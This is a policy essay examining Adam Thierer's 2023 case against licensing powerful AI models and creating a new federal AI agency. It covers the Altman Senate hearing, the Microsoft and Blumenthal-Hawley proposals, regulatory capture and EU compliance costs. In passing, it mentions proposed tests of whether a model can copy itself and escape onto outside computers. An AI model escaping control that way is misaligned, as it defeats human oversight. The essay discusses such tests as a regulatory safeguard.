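# Adam Thierer's 2023 case against AI licensing and a new federal AI agency

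## The May 2023 Senate hearing and Thierer's starting position

Adam Thierer is an American technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank whose stated mission is to promote free markets and limited, effective government. He spent much of 2023 arguing against proposals to require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to get a government licence and to have Congress create a new federal agency to issue it. Academics had proposed versions of both ideas for years. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, endorsed them before a US Senate subcommittee.

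The dispute is largely about whether the state should check a product before anyone can use it or act once it has hurt someone. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina gave an example of each at the hearing, whose official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Nobody can build a nuclear power plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses it. A manufacturer can sell a ladder without a licence, but if the ladder fails, the injured buyer can sue. Graham added that there are also standards for making ladders, so acting after the harm does not have to mean having no rules.

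A few terms recur in the debate:

- A licensing regime forbids a developer to build or release a covered AI model without a government permit, which the government can withdraw.
- Registration is a duty to tell the government that a model exists and disclose facts about it, without waiting for case-by-case approval.
- An "FDA for algorithms" is an agency that would approve AI systems before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs.
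- A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.
- Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they do.
- Regulatory capture is the tendency of an agency to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.
- Permissionless innovation is Thierer's default rule: people may build and sell new technology without prior approval, and the law deals with harms as they appear.
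- The precautionary principle is the opposite default, which holds a technology back until its makers show that it is safe enough.
- An ex post remedy is a legal response after harm or wrongdoing, such as a lawsuit, a product recall or a fine.

### What Altman proposed

The subcommittee, chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, heard from Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. The mood was friendly. O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023) that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before the hearing. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

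In his prepared text, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. The "or" leaves a good deal open, since registration gives the government information but no veto. In the room he spoke of licences. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day, and Altman gave the fullest version of his plan in reply:

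1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. One example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether the model met those standards.

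Graham pressed Altman on the first item, asking whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Altman said it clearly should.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how to define which AI models would be subject to licensing, and Altman offered two options. The easy one was a compute threshold, which Congress would have to let someone adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate. His examples were the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

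Those examples are in tension with what he told Senator Mazie Hirono, which was that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), not for what models could do in 2023. Yet he had already told Senator Josh Hawley that the power of these models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and a licensing threshold based on persuasion might have covered OpenAI's own GPT-4 immediately.

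Altman wanted startups, individual researchers and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to run and modify) below the licensing threshold to continue under a different framework. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and warned against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. He said smaller models can still cause great harm and their makers would still have some rules to follow. He also said that regulation might slow American industry while China moved ahead, a danger Thierer had been warning about for months.

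### The other witnesses and the senators

Marcus wanted more than Altman did. He told Durbin that existing agencies could respond in some ways, but that the number of risks and the expertise needed to address them probably called for a Cabinet-level organisation. He told Kennedy that he would start with a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them, and more money for safety research. His trigger differed from Altman's, as he worried most about products that reach something like 100 million people without any outside review. Marcus also raised regulatory capture as a risk of the agency he was recommending, since heavy rules might keep out smaller companies and change nothing else.

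Montgomery argued for what IBM called "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular high-risk uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency, she answered "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She reasoned that regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new body could delay action on present harms. But she agreed with Senator Chris Coons that those regulators were short of resources and legal powers. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble body to monitor AI, she said "absolutely", before returning to the skills and resources needed to regulate uses.

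Two senators had doubts about a new agency, although nobody on the panel had come to make the full case against one. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and proposed a federal right to sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still outmaneuver them if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

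### Thierer before the hearing

Thierer had long been making that case. In September 2014 he published an essay against a proposed Federal Robotics Commission. The second edition of his book *Permissionless Innovation* came out in 2016, and in 2020 he co-wrote another essay against such proposals, "No New Tech Bureaucracy". By his own account, he worked at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, the Progress & Freedom Foundation (as its president) and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University before joining R Street. In early 2023 he also sat on the AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. Montgomery was also a member.

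Thierer describes the precautionary principle as treating inventions as guilty until proven innocent. His case for permissionless innovation is partly historical. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he wrote that Steve Jobs and Bill Gates did not need a licence to launch a computer or a program, whereas broadcasters had to deal with the Federal Communications Commission. He blames that agency's licensing policies for the failure in the 1950s of DuMont, an aspiring national television network, after which viewers waited some 30 years for Fox to become the fourth national network. The DuMont story is good evidence that a licensing agency can shelter incumbents, but it is weaker evidence about Altman's plan, because broadcast regulators were dividing limited airwaves among rivals, while an AI agency could in principle license everyone who passed its tests.

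Thierer's position was also less absolute than the slogan suggests. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, listed new bodies that others had proposed, including an "FDA for algorithms", an AI Control Council and a National Algorithmic Technology Safety Administration. He accepted that some additional rules set in advance "may eventually become more necessary", but thought it sensible to use existing remedies before adding new rules and agencies. He wanted courts, consumer protection law and product recalls to serve as the backstop. That puts him near Hawley on timing, though Hawley wanted to create a new right to sue and Thierer wanted to rely on existing law.

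### The speech Altman did not give

On 15 May, the day before the hearing, the R Street Institute published Thierer's essay *What OpenAI's Sam Altman Should Say at the Senate AI Hearing*. Most of it is a speech in Altman's voice, built around three requests to the senators.

Thierer has his imagined Altman begin by telling the senators that the greatest risk is stopping AI progress. He supports this with economic evidence, citing a 2018 McKinsey forecast that AI would add $13 trillion to global economic activity by 2030 and official figures that put the digital economy at 10.3 percent of US output and 8 million jobs in 2021. American firms made up 18 of the world's 25 largest technology companies by market value, while Europe, which regulated more heavily, had fallen behind.

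These numbers show how large the American industry is, but not that light regulation made it so. Thierer gave broader explanations elsewhere. In *Statement for the Record on "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities"*, Thierer (2023) credited freedom to innovate, research universities, openness to foreign talent and investment, and flexible negotiation between government and industry. He had also credited venture capital in an earlier opinion piece for The Hill. The word "greatest" is also only an assertion, because the speech includes no comparison between the harm from delay and the kind of disaster Altman had in mind.

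Thierer's second request is to use existing government agencies. He counts 2.1 million federal civilian employees, 15 Cabinet agencies, 50 independent commissions and more than 430 departments, and he points to several agencies already considering how to handle AI, including the Federal Trade Commission, the FDA and the road-safety regulator. He wants Congress to ask the White House science office to review all the agencies and policies that do or could govern AI. He suspects the review might find too many rules rather than too few.

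A headcount does not show whether any of these bodies could examine a frontier model, and Coons raised this weakness when he complained about resources at the hearing. The point is stronger for ordinary uses of AI because, as Montgomery told the senators, a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible for it, whether a person or a program made the decision.

Thierer's third request is that Congress fill the gaps only after such a review, and do so flexibly. Driverless cars, medical software and hiring tools raise different problems, so he wants policy to focus on how systems perform rather than how they are designed. If developers had to make a system perfectly transparent or explainable before launch, he argues, paperwork would hold up everything. His model is the voluntary risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),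 a federal standards body. He proposes a standing committee instead of "an expensive and cumbersome new regulatory bureaucracy". NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, would form the committee to bring the parties together as problems arise, but it would have no power to stop a release.

Thierer rejected a new AI regulator in print a day before Altman asked the Senate for one. Altman's actual testimony matched parts of the script Thierer had written for him, such as the enthusiasm about AI's benefits and the wish for American leadership. But they disagreed about what the law should regulate. Thierer's examples were uses of AI, each with a regulator or court that could respond when something went wrong. Altman wanted to license general-purpose models before anyone had chosen a use for them, on the theory that some harms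 would be too large to wait for. His testimony gave Thierer a concrete plan to argue against, though Altman changed his position in 2025.

### Thierer's main texts of 2023

The dates below come from Thierer's running list of his work, except for the exact days of the first two policy studies, which come from the footnotes to his House testimony, Thierer (2024), in *White House Overreach on AI*. The March and September statements were submissions for the record, and none of these texts was oral testimony. The March statement appears in the appendix to the official hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

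- 8 March: statement for the record of a Senate hearing on AI's risks and opportunities (written submission to Congress).
- 30 March: *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (policy study).
- 20 April: *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (policy study).
- 15 May: the speech for Altman (commentary).
- 16 May: "Here Come the Code Cops", a response to the hearing published the same day (commentary).
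- 29 May: an essay on Microsoft's plan for AI licensing (commentary).
- 5 June: "The Problem with AI Licensing & an 'FDA for Algorithms'", with Neil Chilson (commentary).
- 12 June: comments to the NTIA on AI accountability (regulatory filing).
- June, day not given: *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics* (policy study).
- 12 September: statement for the record of a hearing on AI transparency (written submission to Congress).
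- 13 September: an essay against the AI framework of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley (commentary).
- 14 September: "Debating Frontier AI Regulation", a panel at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (public debate).

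## A new federal AI agency

On 5 June 2023, three weeks after the hearing, Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), published *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* with the R Street Institute. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, ran the same text on its blog. Most of the argument is about the agency that would issue the licences. Thierer and Chilson mainly argue that such an agency would have no special expertise to offer and that the leading AI companies would probably steer it.

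### The argument from expertise

Their reasoning on expertise goes like this:

1. Congress sets up an agency when a problem needs specialist knowledge that Congress lacks.
2. Problems that need different kinds of knowledge belong in different agencies.
3. AI has a common technical core, but people use it in every industry, and the risks in transport or policing look nothing like the risks in music or gaming.
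4. Deciding whether and how to regulate a use therefore takes knowledge of that field, which dozens of existing agencies already have.
5. An agency in charge of every use would make policy for the whole economy. It would be a "shadow legislator", replacing Congress and parts of many other agencies.

This is a good argument against the Cabinet-level organisation that Gary Marcus wanted, an idea revived in a 2026 bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A body that wrote the AI rules for lending, surgery and trucking would have to hire the kinds of people who already work for the banking, medical and road-safety regulators. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group based at Stanford University, reached a similar view in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They counted at least eight agencies with some authority over AI and advised against adding a "super-regulator". They wrote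 that Congress would struggle to divide the powers without duplication, and that the new body would lack deep knowledge of any particular field.

The argument is much weaker against Altman's proposal for an agency that would license only models above a capability threshold. Testing whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers takes knowledge of AI models, and a transport or banking regulator has no advantage over a new agency in acquiring it. Thierer and Chilson acknowledge that there may be "some advantage in collecting the technical expertise in one place". They treat this advantage as minor because all their examples are uses of AI, but an agency that examined frontier models would need mainly technical expertise.

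The "shadow legislator" argument is also too broad, because it would count against the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy. Thierer and Chilson rely on the FTC to police AI. An agency can cover many industries without becoming a second Congress if the law limits it to certain kinds of harm.

They also claim that Washington has never put one regulator in charge of a general-purpose technology, such as software, computers or home electronics. That is broadly right, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is an exception, because it sets technical standards for any device that emits a radio signal. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, describes this role in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). His favourite example was Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy. The FCC's standard covered the toy's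 signal but not its design.

### What the existing agencies can do

The case against a new agency depends on existing agencies being able to do the work. Thierer and Chilson repeat the point, from the speech Thierer had written for Altman, that the federal government already has 2.1 million civilian workers and hundreds of bodies. More usefully, they list the powers these agencies have. The road-safety regulator, the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall defective products, and the FTC and similar state offices can pursue unfair or deceptive algorithms.

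*Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published in the week of the hearing by the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, cites better evidence than the headcount. In April 2023, the Justice Department, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission jointly announced that they would enforce their existing laws against companies working with AI.

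The inventory shows that laws already applied to AI in 2023, but it does not show that the agencies were ready. A large share of those 2.1 million people work for the armed forces or in veterans' hospitals, and the recall powers cover particular products, such as cars and medical devices. If a general-purpose chatbot helped someone design a pathogen, it is far from clear which of the three agencies could recall it.

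The FDA is Thierer's best example of an existing agency regulating AI. By October 2022 it had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, the first of them in 1995, according to Guha and colleagues. This suggests that a sector regulator can learn to handle AI without a new agency. But the example is awkward for Thierer because the FDA did this largely by reviewing devices before sale, a method he and Chilson oppose for algorithms in general.

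Guha and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that agencies will use their enforcement powers. Sponsors of clinical trials must report their results to a federal database or risk penalties of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials broke the reporting rules, but officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided punishing anyone.

Thierer defended the existing agencies at a panel on 14 September 2023, recorded in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). He said it was not usually his role to be "an apologist for the administrative state". He asked why the government should add new layers before it had used all the authority it already had.

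Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who then directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, agreed with much of this but saw two gaps. She thought the country lacked the means to regulate AI systems that act on their own in markets and politics. She also thought that academic laboratories could no longer reproduce or test the most advanced models, so the government could see very little of what companies were building.

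Thierer replied that he could not name a technology that people had studied more thoroughly before it spread, whereas the internet had caught lawmakers off guard in 1996. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of neglect, but Hadfield's complaint was about access. Public discussion of AI, however extensive, will not give officials the results of a company's tests on its own unreleased model.

### Who would control the agency

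Thierer and Chilson argue that every agency tends towards regulatory capture. They think the danger is greatest when an agency regulates a single industry, because the agency and the industry both prefer to avoid disruption. Established AI companies would help shape the first rules and would gain from any that raised their rivals' costs. The public might end up worse off than with no AI agency, and open-source developers would probably be among those harmed.

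People who wanted more regulation than Thierer did also worried about regulatory capture. Marcus had raised it at the hearing. Guha and colleagues write that some of the rules the industry supports may reflect capture, and that licensing is the starkest case because it can set standards that only a few companies can meet. Wheeler's account is the most persuasive, because he favours regulation and ran the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He writes that broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices as well as prevent interference, but over time the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

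This argument is in tension with the one from expertise, because each is sound against a different kind of agency and weaker against the other. Thierer and Chilson describe an overly broad agency that regulates the entire economy when they discuss expertise, but a narrow one that serves a single industry when they discuss capture. A broad agency would deal with banks, hospitals, carmakers and software companies, whose interests often conflict, so no single group could easily capture it. A narrow agency for frontier models would deal with only a handful of companies and be at real risk of capture, but it would also have the distinct expertise that they say an AI agency would lack.

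Industry can capture existing agencies too. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates those fees with the industry every five years, reports to companies on how it spent them, and meets industry far more often than it meets the public. These arrangements give companies a channel for influence, but they do not prove that the FDA has approved anything it should have refused. Still, Thierer wants to rely on the FDA, and sending AI questions to a dozen older agencies means accepting whatever capture already exists in each.

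### The European cost estimate

Rules can only raise rivals' costs if they are expensive to follow. On 12 June, Thierer replied to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, for instance through audits. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, he wrote that the European Commission "itself estimates" that the mandates in the European Union's AI Act would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 upfront, plus $71,400 a year.

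His footnote leads to Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which gives the numbers in euros. A euro was worth a little more than a dollar in June 2023, so the slip slightly understated his case. The Commission paid for the study, but the study's legal notice states that it reflects only the authors' views.

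The estimate is also narrower than "the mandates", since it covers a company that has no quality management system (documented, audited procedures for building and checking products), sets one up and takes one AI product through certification. Setting up the system costs €80,100 to €160,100, and most of the rest goes on audits, information security and paperwork. Nearly all of the yearly €71,400 is the salary of one person who keeps the system up to date. A company that already has such a system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 upfront instead.

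The upfront figure is for a firm of 100 employees. Renda and colleagues treat about half of the set-up cost as fixed and the other half as varying with staff numbers, so the cost for a smaller firm can also be calculated. The table adds the first year's upkeep to the upfront cost. The €10 million turnover is the average for a small or medium-sized European firm, according to Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament. The startup's revenue is illustrative, and €200 billion is roughly Microsoft's revenue in its 2023 financial year.

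| Company | Yearly revenue | First-year cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with 10 employees | €1 million | €177,000–252,000 | 18–25% |
| Firm with 100 employees | €10 million | €264,000–401,000 | 2.6–4.0% |
| Technology giant, paying the same as the firm above | €200 billion | €264,000–401,000 | about 0.0002% |

In practice, a very large company would pay more, since its products and organisation are more complex. But even a bill a hundred times as large would come to only 0.02 percent of its revenue. At the 10 percent profit margin Voss gives for the average firm, the first-year cost would take between a quarter and two-fifths of that firm's annual profit. Thierer's basic point, that a fixed compliance cost favours large companies, holds despite the errors in his citation.

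CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, stresses in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only providers of high-risk systems must have a quality system. The researchers assumed that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. A firm can also spread the cost of its quality system over later products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff called it "misleading" to count the cost of quality systems at all, since most AI companies already had them. Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have one, and warned that the expense could deter new entrants.

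Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out outside legal advice, which could cost from €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the revenue a company loses while it waits for its certificate. A later estimate from the German AI Association, cited in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, put the running cost at €300,000 a year. That figure comes from an industry group, but it suggests that Thierer was not exaggerating the scale of the costs.

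The bigger problem is that the example does not fit Altman's plan. Altman wanted a threshold that would leave startups and most open-source developers outside the licensing regime, so most of the small firms in Thierer's warning would have paid nothing for a licence. The example bites in two situations:

- **The threshold falls.** This could easily happen. Guha and colleagues note that better methods keep drawing advanced capabilities out of smaller models, so a regulator that uses size as its test may have to keep lowering the bar. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already held more than 120,000 models when they wrote, and even a small fraction of those could swamp an agency.
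- **A newcomer builds a frontier model.** Here the European sum hardly matters. Representative Ted Lieu of California told the Brookings audience that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 Nvidia chips. Even at $10,000 a chip that is $250 million of hardware, and €401,000 is less than 0.2 percent of it. A frontier licence might cost far more than a European certificate, but Thierer gave no estimate of that, and for a company in a race the wait for approval could hurt more than the fee.

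The European figures are also evidence about approval before sale, not about who gives it. The AI Act attaches its high-risk duties to particular uses, such as deciding who gets into a school, and in the procedure that Thierer's figures describe, independent testing bodies do the certifying. A sector regulator that demanded the same paperwork would impose the same burden. Renda and colleagues estimate that registration, by contrast, would cost only about €200 per product.

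### Use by use, or a dedicated regulator

Thierer and Chilson want policymakers to assess each use of AI separately, asking whom it affects and what is likely to happen, and then whether competition, reputation or a private code of conduct already limits the risk. If a serious risk remains and no regulator is addressing it, Thierer and Chilson would first strengthen an existing agency that knows the industry.

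In the NTIA filing, Thierer again backs the voluntary NIST framework and regular meetings of developers and other interested parties. He would encourage audits but not require them. A financial auditor can check whether the numbers add up, but an auditor of algorithms has to weigh privacy against accuracy or safety, and there is no correct answer. The June essay adds a more practical objection, which is that companies update some systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be out of date before anyone finished it.

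Lieu, one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree, doubted that Congress could work this way. He had called for a dedicated agency four months before Altman did. In *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, Lieu (2023) wrote that he and his staff had needed more than two years to draft a single bill on police use of facial recognition, and that passing it would take even longer. He argued that an agency has experts and can reverse its own mistakes without a new act of Congress. He thought well of the NIST framework but pointed out that companies don't have to follow it.

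By September, Lieu had softened on the need for a single new agency. He told Brookings that "Congress does not have the bandwidth or the capacity" to write a law for every harmful use, but he was now "agnostic" between a single agency like the FDA and more power for perhaps eight existing ones. He wanted an expert commission to advise on the choice. Giving existing agencies more power is close to what Thierer and Chilson recommend for the gaps they expect to find. The main disagreement is over how much new authority those agencies need and how soon.

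Thierer's own filing somewhat weakens his argument here. He warned the NTIA that agencies risk overreach when they fit new technologies into old legal frameworks, and said that no agency could require AI audits without clear authority from Congress. That is a respectable constitutional position, but it means that whenever an existing agency reaches the limits of its powers, the question goes back to Congress as Lieu described it.

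The Supreme Court has since made this harder. Its June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute cites the ruling and concludes that Congress should spell out the powers of any new AI agency. But the ruling is at least as much of a problem for older agencies that apply statutes written before modern AI.

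Wheeler took a position between Altman's and Thierer's. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" and rejected the other third, the licence. In his 2024 Brookings essay, he argued for a new agency that would bring together companies, government and civil society to write standards for the effects of AI. The agency would then enforce those standards on everyone, not just the makers of the largest models. He had concluded from his time at the FCC that industrial-age laws and regulators were often inadequate for digital businesses.

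Much of Wheeler's proposal is close to Thierer's position. Both want rules about outcomes instead of design, and both want the interested parties to work together. They disagree about enforcement. Wheeler's objections to licensing do not apply to the agency he proposes, but the argument about regulatory capture still does, because large companies would have the most staff to send to the meetings where the standards are written.

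Guha and colleagues would start with a system for reporting harmful incidents, like those the FDA and the aviation regulator already run, because it needs relatively little technical capacity and would show where the real problems are. They also suggest outside auditors, under an oversight body like the one that supervises the auditors of public companies. Neither idea requires a super-regulator, though both go further than Thierer's voluntary measures.

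A register of models would make incident reports more useful by helping officials tell which model each one concerns. Registration is also where the two sides came closest to agreeing. Thierer told the Brookings panel that he was "all right with certain types of registration". Hadfield wanted to begin with registration, under a proposal she had written with Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the Stanford group.

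They may not have meant the same thing. Hadfield called registration the "seed crystal" of a future agency and expected licensing to follow. Under her plan, nobody could sell or use an unregistered frontier model, and a developer could lose its registration for supplying the wrong customers. Guha and colleagues warn that a register can become a licence in practice when the government must approve each entry, as it does for pesticides.

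## Licences for powerful models and computing power

Two plans in 2023 would have introduced licences without first creating the register that Hadfield wanted. Microsoft published one on 25 May, nine days after Altman's testimony, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced the other on 8 September. Thierer responded to each plan within five days.

### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) treats AI as a stack of layers and proposes different rules for three of them:

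- **Applications.** Existing law would apply, and agencies would hire more AI experts.
- **Models.** A new agency would license the development and release of a small number of "highly capable" models.
- **Data centres.** Anyone running the computers on which those models are tested or used would need a licence too.

Microsoft and Thierer hardly differ on applications. Their quarrel is over the other two layers.

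To get a model licence, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have inside and outside experts test the model, and keep monitoring it after release. Microsoft would start with a compute threshold, but it called compute an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last and wanted to replace it with a test of capabilities "in short order".

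The data-centre licence goes further than anything in the plan Altman gave Senator Kennedy. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and perhaps help to enforce export controls. They would also follow a version of the "know your customer" rule, which requires banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Operators would check who was using a model for sensitive purposes, and might also report any customer whose use of compute looked like a large training run.

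Microsoft would have been one of the main licence holders, which fits Thierer's warning about regulatory capture. But the leading companies disagreed about licensing. Google preferred to have existing regulators update their rules and report any gaps, according to Fortune (2023). A source at Anthropic told TIME that the company thought it was too early to discuss licensing, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, had called licensing "bad policy".

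Thierer replied on 29 May with the essay "Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control". He saw the plan as an attempt to control computing itself.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The senators' framework was an outline for a bill, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. Inside Global Tech quotes him calling the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts: a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

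The senators' proposal covered more models than Microsoft's. According to Mintz (2023), a law firm, it applied to "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and models "used in high-risk situations". A small company's medical or hiring tool might therefore have needed a licence, even if it took little computing power to build. The wording was also loose, because the senators promised a licensing regime but said companies would have to "register".

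In May, Hawley had doubted that any agency could stay independent and proposed a right to sue instead, but the framework included both an oversight body and a right to sue. Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), mentions enforcement by the oversight body, private lawsuits, and export controls to keep technology from adversaries.

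On 12 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed the framework before the senators' subcommittee. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, called the licensing regime a "sensible balance" and asked Congress to add licensed data centres and customer checks. He also wanted "safety brakes" to shut off any AI that runs a power grid or similar system. He conceded that few AI systems had that kind of control yet, but he did not think this was a reason to wait.

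Thierer published his answer, "Blumenthal-Hawley AI Regulatory Framework Escalates the War on Computation", the next day. In October 2023 he predicted that licences and new agencies would doom any AI bill that included them. Four months after publishing the answer, Thierer (2024) still recommended it, in *We Need Federal Preemption of State & Local AI Regulation*, to readers worried about rules that treat innovators as "guilty until proven innocent".

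### The case for checking first

The fullest argument for licensing that year came from Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Hadfield was one of the co-authors. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate after the fact:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what a model can do when it goes on sale.
2. Nobody knows how to make a released model reliably refuse harmful requests.
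3. Capabilities spread. People can steal a model, copy it or download it, and then no one can take it back.

These points challenge Thierer's reliance on remedies that apply after a problem appears, such as recalls and lawsuits. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of strangers have saved on their own machines. If one of those people causes a disaster with it, a lawsuit against the developer comes too late to protect the victims.

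Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, which might include licences. The standards would require risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release. But they thought licences suitable only for the riskiest activities, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

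### Learning by trial and error

Thierer's main reply is in R Street Policy Study No. 291, published in June. Thierer (2024) notes in his blog archive that he finished it before Microsoft and OpenAI put forward their plans. In it, he argues mostly against proposals for worldwide control, especially those of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and the March 2023 open letter calling for laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Some of his arguments therefore apply poorly to an American licence.

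The argument about learning does apply to these licences. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that people discover better and safer ways of doing things by trying them, and that requiring approval first cuts this learning short. He cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who claims that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States. This loss is easy to overlook because people never see the products that regulation prevented.

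Microsoft's blueprint supports Thierer's objection. The company admitted that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's capabilities only through controlled releases to users. A regulator that required complete knowledge before any release would be setting an impossible condition. But a licence could allow a small release first and a larger one later, so the objection is good against slow, all-or-nothing approval but weaker against approval in stages.

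Thierer quotes Bostrom's argument that humanity cannot use trial and error on risks to its own existence, because it might not survive the first error. Thierer points out that Bostrom also thought halting technological development would be unrealistic and itself catastrophic. But Bostrom wanted to slow particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and licensing a handful of models is much closer to that than to a halt.

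Much therefore depends on whether the irreversible harms are real. At Brookings, Thierer dismissed some of them as "hypothetical things pulled from the pages of sci-fi novels". Lieu had just described an exercise by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, whose students used chatbots for about an hour and came up with a way to design a harmful virus. By Lieu's account, the students had a plan but did not try to make anything. The exercise is worrying evidence, but it does not show that the models of 2023 could cause a pandemic, because much of the difficulty of building a biological weapon is in the laboratory work.

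### Where he accepts precaution

In the June study, Thierer allows that precaution may be needed for "pervasive automated policing efforts involving facial recognition". He says much the same about lethal autonomous weapons, such as drones that select and attack people without a human decision. He writes that everyone would agree that the risks from such weapons are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". Even so, he expects a worldwide ban on them to fail and thinks voluntary codes may sometimes be the only option.

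Both exceptions are uses of AI, which fits his view that the law should regulate how people use a system rather than how it is designed. But he justifies the weapons exception on a different ground, that the harm would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. A general-purpose model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would cause the same kind of harm, so by his own test he could accept a precautionary rule for such a model if he thought the danger likely enough. Much of his disagreement with Anderljung and colleagues is therefore about the evidence for that danger, and new evidence could narrow it.

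### Uranium, chips and code

Thierer doubts that officials could enforce a licensing requirement even if Congress wanted one. He quotes John Villasenor, a Brookings scholar, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to handle and useful for few other things, whereas data and computing power are "readily accessible" and have endless legitimate uses. Thierer adds that even uranium is hard to control. In early 2023 international inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons of it had gone missing in Libya. He expects algorithms to be even harder to control.

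Thierer also writes that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. His source is a 2016 article, and by 2023 this was no longer true of the models that anyone proposed to license. The machine Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa had more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Very few companies can design or make the best of these chips. Lieu told Brookings that the power such systems use "can be seen from space". He concluded that a register might add little, because the government already knew who was building large models.

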